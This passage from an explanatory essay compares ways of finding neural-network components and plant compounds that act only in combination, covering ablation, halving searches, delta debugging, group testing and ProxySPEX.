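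### A synergistic core, in another sense of synergy

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report synergy on a much larger scale, among the attention heads of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They had each model write 100-token responses to prompts from six categories of task, and recorded the size of every head's output at each token. They then calculated how much information each pair of heads carried over time that neither head carried alone, and ranked the heads by synergy relative to redundancy. Heads in the middle layers ranked highest and formed a synergistic core, while early and late layers were mainly redundant. This pattern was missing at the start of Pythia-1B's training and emerged gradually.

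This kind of synergy concerns what an observer can learn from the heads' activity, not the effect of ablating them, so it can disagree completely with an interaction term. Suppose components A and B are each independently on or off with equal probability.

| Components on | Score if the two add | Score if exactly one must be on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 1 |
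| Both | 2 | 0 |
| **Interaction term** | **0** | **−2** |

In the additive case, the interaction term is zero, but the state of A or B alone gives 0.5 bits of information about the score, and the two together give 1.5. At least 0.5 bits are therefore synergistic in the information-theoretic sense. In the last column, neither component's state alone gives any information about the score, but together they determine it exactly. This is pure information-theoretic synergy, yet the interaction term is negative, as it would be for redundant components.

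Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also ran ablations. Removing heads in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' outputs more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant ones. These results are evidence that the ranking identifies important heads, but they do not show that those heads interact, because the experiments did not compare the effect of ablating heads together with the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. The ranking may also identify the middle layers more than particular heads within them. Comparing the top-ranked heads with random heads from the same layers would help test this.

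### How often testing one component at a time would mislead

Nobody has chosen pairs of components at random from a language model and measured what proportion interact. In most of these experiments, researchers studied components they already expected to matter, often in GPT-2 Small, and most of the models had fewer than ten billion parameters. The results therefore cannot be used to estimate an error rate for one-component searches, though they suggest which uses of such a search are risky.

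Measuring how much a component contributes is the riskiest use of ablation. If the rest of the model compensates for 70% of a layer's direct effect, removing the layer reveals less than a third of that effect. Rushing and Nanda found that the shortfall for a single head varies unpredictably between tokens, so a researcher cannot correct for it by multiplying every result by the same number.

Errors in measuring a component's importance matter less when the aim is only to find the most important components. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they often still rank highest even when the fractional error is large. Ahmad and colleagues found that most of the later units they tested opposed the one or two main verdict neurons, but swapping those neurons still lowered the score by more than half.

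The search is most likely to miss a component completely when several can do the same job. A researcher who set a threshold of 5% would discard the previous-token head in GPT-2 Small, whose removal reduced performance by 1.9%, and even the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 Medium when removed together. The isolation test can instead miss components that work only in combination. In GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit, it could miss the inputs to a copying head, even though the head needs all of them.

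## Searching for parts that work only together

A chemist with a few fractions can test every combination. For n parts, Dettweiler and colleagues count 2^n − n − 1 combinations of two or more, which is every set except the n single parts and the empty set.

| Parts | Pairs | Combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 8 | 28 | 247 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 22 | 231 | 4,194,281 |

The last row uses the number of fractions the team collected from the water portion of hairy pinweed. Testing only pairs takes far fewer assays, but it misses an effect that needs three fractions, and 231 checkerboard assays would still be a lot of work. Dettweiler and colleagues let each chemist decide how much of this effort is worthwhile.

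### Adding the known partner to every test

Synergy-directed fractionation works like the ordinary procedure, except that the chemist tests every fraction together with a compound already known to be active and follows the fraction that most strengthens that compound's effect. *Synergy Directed Fractionation* (Cech, 2011) describes screening crude extracts for synergy first, then repeating the synergy assay after each separation until the chemist can isolate the compounds responsible. The assay has to include doses of the known compound that are too low to work alone.

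The standard example is goldenseal, a North American woodland herb that contains berberine. Ettefagh (2013), in *Inhibiting Antimicrobial Resistance in Staphylococcus aureus Using Natural Products*, describes how a group in North Carolina began by comparing ethanol extracts of the roots with extracts of the leaves and stems. They measured the berberine in each extract and set the doses by berberine content, so an extract should have behaved like pure berberine if nothing else in it mattered.

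In checkerboard assays with added berberine, the root extract had an FIC sum of 0.75 and the leaf extract 0.375. Berberine combined with itself gave 1.00, as expected for a sham combination. The leaves evidently contained something that made berberine more active, although their extract had only half as much berberine as the root extract.

The group then made a chloroform extract of the leaves and separated it twice, choosing the fraction that helped berberine most each time.

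| Sample combined with berberine | MIC of the sample alone (micrograms per millilitre) | FIC sum |
|---|---|---|
| Chloroform extract | 100 | 0.19 |
| Fraction 4 (of six) | Over 50 | 0.13 |
| Subfraction 2 (of six) | Over 50 | 0.03 |

Fraction 4 had no effect alone at 50 micrograms per millilitre, the highest concentration that would dissolve, so a chemist running an ordinary search would have discarded it. But it lowered berberine's MIC from 150 to 4.7, or five twofold steps. As with piperine, the FIC sum is less certain, because an inactive sample has no MIC of its own.

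Subfraction 2 yielded three closely related plant compounds called flavonoids. Cech notes that the most abundant of them works only with berberine, and that ordinary bioassay-guided fractionation would probably have missed it. Like 5'-methoxyhydnocarpin and piperine, the flavonoids block the pump that expels berberine. According to Science-Based Medicine's *scientific evidence for synergy in a botanical product*, they did not make berberine more effective against bacteria that lacked the pump, which is good evidence that they work by blocking it.

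The same account reports that the flavonoids were up to 50 times as concentrated in the leaves as in the roots, while berberine was five times as concentrated in the roots as in the leaves. A chemist looking for the strongest antibiotic would therefore have started with the roots, where the synergists are less concentrated.

The method's main limitation is that the chemist must already know one of the partners. With goldenseal this was easy, because berberine was a well-known antibiotic. When the activity of the sponge *Agelas axifera* vanished on fractionation, the chemists had no known active compound to add to the fractions.

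To get around this, Ettefagh combined each fraction with the crude extract instead of with berberine. The extract must contain both partners, even if neither has been identified. A fraction that contains the main antibiotic should only add to the extract's activity, while one that contains a synergist should have a more than additive effect. Fraction 4 gave an FIC sum of 0.32 and fraction 5 gave 0.82, so this test also pointed to fraction 4. The group did not pursue the method because they already had berberine, but Ettefagh suggests it for extracts with no known active compound.

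### Halving with the other half in place

A researcher working on a network can do something similar with more control by keeping a chosen set of parts running while searching among the others. The researcher does not need to know either partner in advance.

In a network with eight parts, a behaviour might need both part 3 and part 6. Halving by isolation then fails at the first step, because neither parts 1 to 4 nor parts 5 to 8 produce the behaviour alone. If no part suppresses the behaviour, each half must contain something the other needs, since the whole network does produce it. The researcher can therefore leave parts 5 to 8 running while dividing up parts 1 to 4, then keep whatever mattered there running while dividing up parts 5 to 8.

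| Test | Parts left running | Behaviour | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | No | Each half contains a needed part |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5 to 8 | No | Part 3 or 4 is needed |
| 4 | 3 and 5 to 8 | Yes | Part 3 is needed; 1, 2 and 4 are not |
| 5 | 3 and 5, 6 | Yes | Parts 7 and 8 are not needed |
| 6 | 3 and 5 | No | Part 6 is needed |
| 7 | 3 and 6 | Yes | Part 5 is not needed |

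Finding the pair this way takes seven tests, whereas testing every pair could take 28. The advantage grows quickly with size. 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs, but halving each side in this way takes only about 20 tests.

If part 3 or part 6 alone is enough to produce the behaviour, keeping the other half in place is a mistake. While parts 5 to 8 are running, part 6 produces the behaviour whatever the researcher does to parts 1 to 4. Testing parts in isolation works well here. Parts 1 to 4 show the behaviour, parts 1 and 2 do not, and part 3 alone does, so three tests find part 3. A researcher who stops there will miss part 6. Finding it requires disabling part 3, seeing that the behaviour persists, and searching again among the remaining seven parts. The search is over when the behaviour disappears with every part found so far disabled.

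The hardest of these cases is a behaviour that needs either parts 3 and 6 together or parts 2 and 7 together. No part produces the behaviour alone, and removing any one part changes nothing because the other pair is still intact. Noising and denoising single components would both miss all four parts.

Halving still succeeds if the researcher splits one half while keeping the other in place. Parts 1 and 2 together with parts 5 to 8 show the behaviour, and a few more tests narrow this to parts 2 and 7. The researcher then disables that pair, repeats the search and finds parts 3 and 6. The whole process takes about 15 tests, compared with 247 possible combinations.

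Disabling a whole pair can hide other pairs that share a member with it. If the behaviour needs either parts 3 and 6 or parts 3 and 7, disabling 3 and 6 breaks both pairs, and the researcher will conclude that there was only one. Disabling one member at a time is safer, because with only part 6 disabled, the behaviour survives and a new search finds parts 3 and 7.

There can be too many working groups of parts for even a careful search to list them all. Suppose a behaviour has ten steps and either of two heads can perform each step. Those twenty heads form 2^10, or 1,024, different minimal circuits. Listing the two heads for each step would be far more useful than listing every circuit. Redundancy like this may explain the interchangeable circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found when they repeated the same search.

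### Delta debugging and group testing

Programmers face a similar problem when a long input crashes a program but only a few pieces of it cause the crash. Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt described an automatic search for those pieces, called delta debugging, in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002). The algorithm cuts the input into chunks and runs the program on each chunk alone, then on the input with each chunk removed. Whenever the program still crashes, the algorithm continues with the smaller input. If none of these smaller inputs crashes the program, the algorithm cuts the input into smaller chunks and tries again.

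In one case, the Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 user actions, and the algorithm reduced these to three. It also reduced an 896-line web page to the single line that caused a crash. Zeller's earlier version of the method, published in 1999, had already searched one half with the other in place to find program changes that cause a failure only in combination.

Delta debugging stops when removing any single remaining piece of the input would prevent the crash. Applied to a network, it would return a circuit that fails if any one component is removed. This may not be the smallest circuit that works, or the only one. If a behaviour needs either components 3 and 6 or components 2 and 7, the algorithm would return one pair without indicating that the other exists.

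Zeller and Hildebrandt also allow a test to have three outcomes: the program crashes in the expected way, runs normally, or does something else, for instance because the shortened input no longer makes sense. They call the third outcome unresolved. Interpretability researchers could use the same category for tests in which a control behaviour fails along with the target.

The number of tests depends on how the responsible pieces are arranged. If only one piece is responsible, the number of tests can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the input's length. In the worst case, an input of n pieces takes n² + 3n tests, which is about a million for 1,024 pieces.

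Group testing is older. The economist Robert Dorfman proposed it in 1943 for finding syphilis among US army recruits. A laboratory pools blood from several people and tests the pool. A negative result clears everyone in it, and a positive one means testing them individually. If 1% of people are infected, pools of 11 require about

1/11 + (1 − 0.99^11) = 0.20

tests per person, a fifth of the usual number.

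Dorfman's scheme assumes an OR, in which one infected sample is enough to make a pool positive. With an AND, a negative result doesn't rule out any part in the pool, because parts 3 and 6 may have been in different pools. A chemist who discards an inactive fraction during ordinary fractionation makes the same assumption as Dorfman. Mathematicians have since studied versions of group testing in which a pool is positive only if it contains every member of some set, and others in which certain samples can make a pool test negative when it would otherwise be positive.

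A yes-or-no test can at best halve the number of remaining possibilities, so finding one pair among 28 takes at least five tests in the worst case, and finding one among 523,776 takes at least 19. Halving with the other half in place took seven tests in the small example and takes about 20 in the large one, so choosing the tests differently could not save many.

### Multiplying the signals of two compounds

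Chemists cannot halve an extract like this, but they can measure what each fraction contains and look for a statistical pattern. The simplest model that allows two compounds to interact is

effect = a + b × A + c × B + d × A × B

where A and B are the amounts of the two compounds and the other letters are constants that the chemist estimates from the data. If A and B can only be 0 or 1, the constant d is exactly the interaction term. The usual analysis leaves out the product A × B and so assumes that d is zero.

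*Interaction Metabolomics to Discover Synergists in Natural Product Mixtures* adds the products of compounds' signals to the analysis. The experimenters used a mass spectrometer, which produces a signal for each kind of ion it detects, to analyse nine mixtures with different amounts of berberine and piperine. Neither compound's signal tracked the inhibition of bacterial growth across the mixtures, but the product of the two signals accounted for 95% of the variation in inhibition.

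They then pretended not to know which compounds mattered, and used a regression method to score every signal by its association with inhibition. Without product terms, the model accounted for 91% of the variation, which would normally inspire confidence, but it gave its highest scores to compounds the experimenters knew to be inactive. With product terms, it accounted for 98.5%, and only five of the 462 variables scored highly. Each of the five was berberine's signal multiplied by the signal of one of the five ions that piperine forms.

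The false result is the more important finding. The two models also had similar prediction errors, at 14.0 and 11.1, so a chemist with an unknown extract could not have told from the first model's fit that its result was false, and could have spent months purifying the wrong compounds. A researcher who fits a purely additive model to a network whose components interact could presumably be misled in the same way.

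Adding a product for each pair of signals makes the analysis much larger. A companion set of mixtures, with berberine but no piperine, initially produced 2,894 signals, which would form 4,186,171 pairs. The experimenters cut the signals to 26 by removing contaminants, signals that varied between repeat measurements, and signals that hardly changed across the mixtures. Removing the constant signals does little harm, because a compound present in equal amounts in every mixture cannot cause differences in activity between them. But the method then cannot find a partner whose amount never varies.

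The berberine and piperine test also favoured the method. The experimenters chose doses at which they knew the pair would interact, and with only nine mixtures and hundreds of variables, some products of these variables could easily have matched the activity by chance. A high score does not establish synergy. In the mixtures without piperine, the product of berberine and what seems to have been an impurity in it scored highly because both rose and fell with the activity. The method therefore produces candidates to test in a checkerboard assay.

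A test on real plants used goldenseal and habanero pepper. The experimenters had considered using capsaicin, the compound that makes peppers hot, as an inactive ingredient in their background mixture, but found that it strengthened berberine's effect. Since the two compounds come from different plants, no ordinary fraction would contain both, so they combined one goldenseal subfraction with each of five pepper subfractions. The usual analysis linked the activity only to berberine, while the analysis with products also linked it to berberine acting together with several relatives of capsaicin.

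Unlike synergy-directed fractionation, this approach does not need a known partner, but it can only find partners that are in the same sample. Separating a mixture to isolate its compounds makes that less likely. NCCIH's *A New Approach for Identifying Synergists in Natural Product Mixtures Proves Useful*, a summary from a US health agency that helped fund the study, says the method might also find compounds that weaken each other.

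### Fitting a model to random ablations

A researcher studying a network can create as many mixtures as the available computing power allows by ablating a different set of parts in each run. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a statistical search of this kind for the words of a prompt. In one example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately treat both "never" and "fails" as positive, although the praise comes from their combination.

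With 100 words, there are about 75 million possible groups of five. SPEX relies on only a few of these being important, which lets it find them in about 20,000 runs. It chooses which words to hide using an error-correcting code. Such codes let a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal, and SPEX uses one to reconstruct the list of words that interact.

Twenty thousand runs per prompt take a lot of compute on a large model. Butler and colleagues reduced the number about tenfold with ProxySPEX, after noticing that interactions tend to be nested. If three words interact strongly, the pairs among them usually do too. When they removed one word at a time from the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest, on both tasks they checked.

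ProxySPEX uses this pattern in three steps.

1. Ablate random sets of parts, keeping each part with a probability of one half, and record the score each time.
2. Fit a collection of small decision trees to predict the score from which parts were present. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Extract the interactions from the fitted trees and keep the strongest.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree that checks for part 3, and checks for part 6 only if part 3 is present, represents an interaction between them without anyone listing the pairs in advance.

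Butler and colleagues applied this to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied three groups of 96 heads, in layers 1 to 3, 14 to 16, and 30 to 32. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history, using 120 questions for fitting and the other 111 for testing. For each group, they ran 5,000 random ablations, which took about two and a half hours on one processor. Testing every pair of heads in a group would take a similar number of ablations, 4,560, but random ablations can also reveal combinations of more than two heads.

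They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep when they limited the number. Models pruned this way answered more test questions correctly than models pruned with an additive function, which gives each head a single weight, and more than the best of 5,000 random choices. This held for all three groups of layers and at every level of pruning they tried. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the fitted function in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

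The pruning result is good evidence that the fitted interactions are useful, since the additive method had the same data. It is weaker evidence about how the heads work, because the score was accuracy, and heads that only add their contributions can appear to interact when measured that way. The test was also small, with each question worth almost one percentage point. Butler and colleagues also set ablated heads to zero, the replacement most likely to cause unrelated damage.

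Their procedure also creates some interaction within each layer. After ablating heads, they scaled up the remaining heads' combined output to compensate for the missing ones, so each head counts double when 16 of the 32 are left and 1.6 times when 20 are left. The effect of one head therefore depends on how many others in its layer are present, even if the heads' effects would otherwise add. They used the same scaling in all three groups of layers, so this does not obviously explain why the interactions were stronger in deeper layers.

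### Large groups, missing traces and suppressors

Random ablation works poorly when a behaviour needs many parts at once. If it needs ten heads and each run keeps each head with a probability of one half, all ten are intact in only one run in 2^10, or 1,024. A researcher would see the behaviour about five times in 5,000 runs. The effect of any single head would be very hard to detect, because the behaviour would appear in one in 512 of the runs that keep that head and in none of the runs that remove it, a difference of about 0.2 percentage points.

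Ablating fewer heads per run makes it easier to find heads that work only together. If each head has a 90% chance of staying, all ten remain in about 35% of runs. But redundancy becomes much harder to find. If any one of ten heads is enough to produce the behaviour, it disappears only when all ten are ablated. This happens once in 1,024 runs if the researcher ablates half the heads, and once in ten billion if they ablate a tenth. The best proportion depends on how the parts combine, which the researcher doesn't yet know, so it would make sense to use several.

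ProxySPEX also depends on interactions among many parts being accompanied by effects of fewer parts. A tree usually splits first on a part that makes a difference on average over the other parts. Parts joined by AND or OR do make such a difference. If a behaviour needs parts 3 and 6, it appears in half of the runs that keep part 3 and in none of the others. But if the behaviour appears when exactly one of the two parts is present, it appears in half of the runs whether or not part 3 is there, so splitting on part 3 first doesn't improve the tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees performed worse on artificial functions made of five-part interactions with no smaller ones.

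Halving can mislead when some parts suppress the behaviour, because it assumes that adding a part never destroys the behaviour. Suppose that, in a network of eight parts, part 3 produces a behaviour by itself, part 1 suppresses it, and part 8 cancels the effect of part 1. The whole network shows the behaviour, but neither half does. Parts 1 to 4 include part 1 without part 8, and parts 5 to 8 lack part 3. The behaviour therefore seems to need parts from both halves working together, even though part 3 can produce it alone.

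If the researcher keeps halving with the other half in place, the search ends with part 3 alone, which is sufficient for the behaviour. The search misses part 8, although removing part 8 from the intact network would destroy the behaviour. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found suggest that suppression of this general kind is common.

There are also mathematical limits on what any search can guarantee. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, proves that many natural questions about circuits are intractable, including how to find the smallest circuit that preserves a network's output on a given input. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve every case of these problems in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Many of them remain hard when particular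 features of the network or circuit are small, and many are hard to solve even approximately.

The proofs concern the worst case for multi-layer perceptrons. They imply that a fast method such as ACDC or ProxySPEX cannot be guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every case, however well it performs on the examples researchers have tried. They do not show that a typical circuit in a trained language model is hard to find.

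Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham also identify easier goals, such as finding a circuit that works and contains at least one component whose removal would break it. Halving can find such a circuit even when some parts suppress the behaviour. The researcher puts 1,024 heads in any order and considers ablating the first head, the first two, the first three and so on. The behaviour is present with no heads ablated and absent with all of them ablated, so it must disappear somewhere along the way. Ten tests are enough to find a point where ablating one more head removes the behaviour.

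The researcher can keep that head and repeat the search on those that remain, finding the needed heads one at a time. If ten heads are all necessary and nothing suppresses the behaviour, this takes about 100 tests, whereas 5,000 tests that each ablate a random half of the heads would probably show the behaviour only about five times. But if general damage builds up as heads are removed, the head whose removal stops the behaviour may have no special role in it. Removing that head may just have added enough damage to make the behaviour fail.
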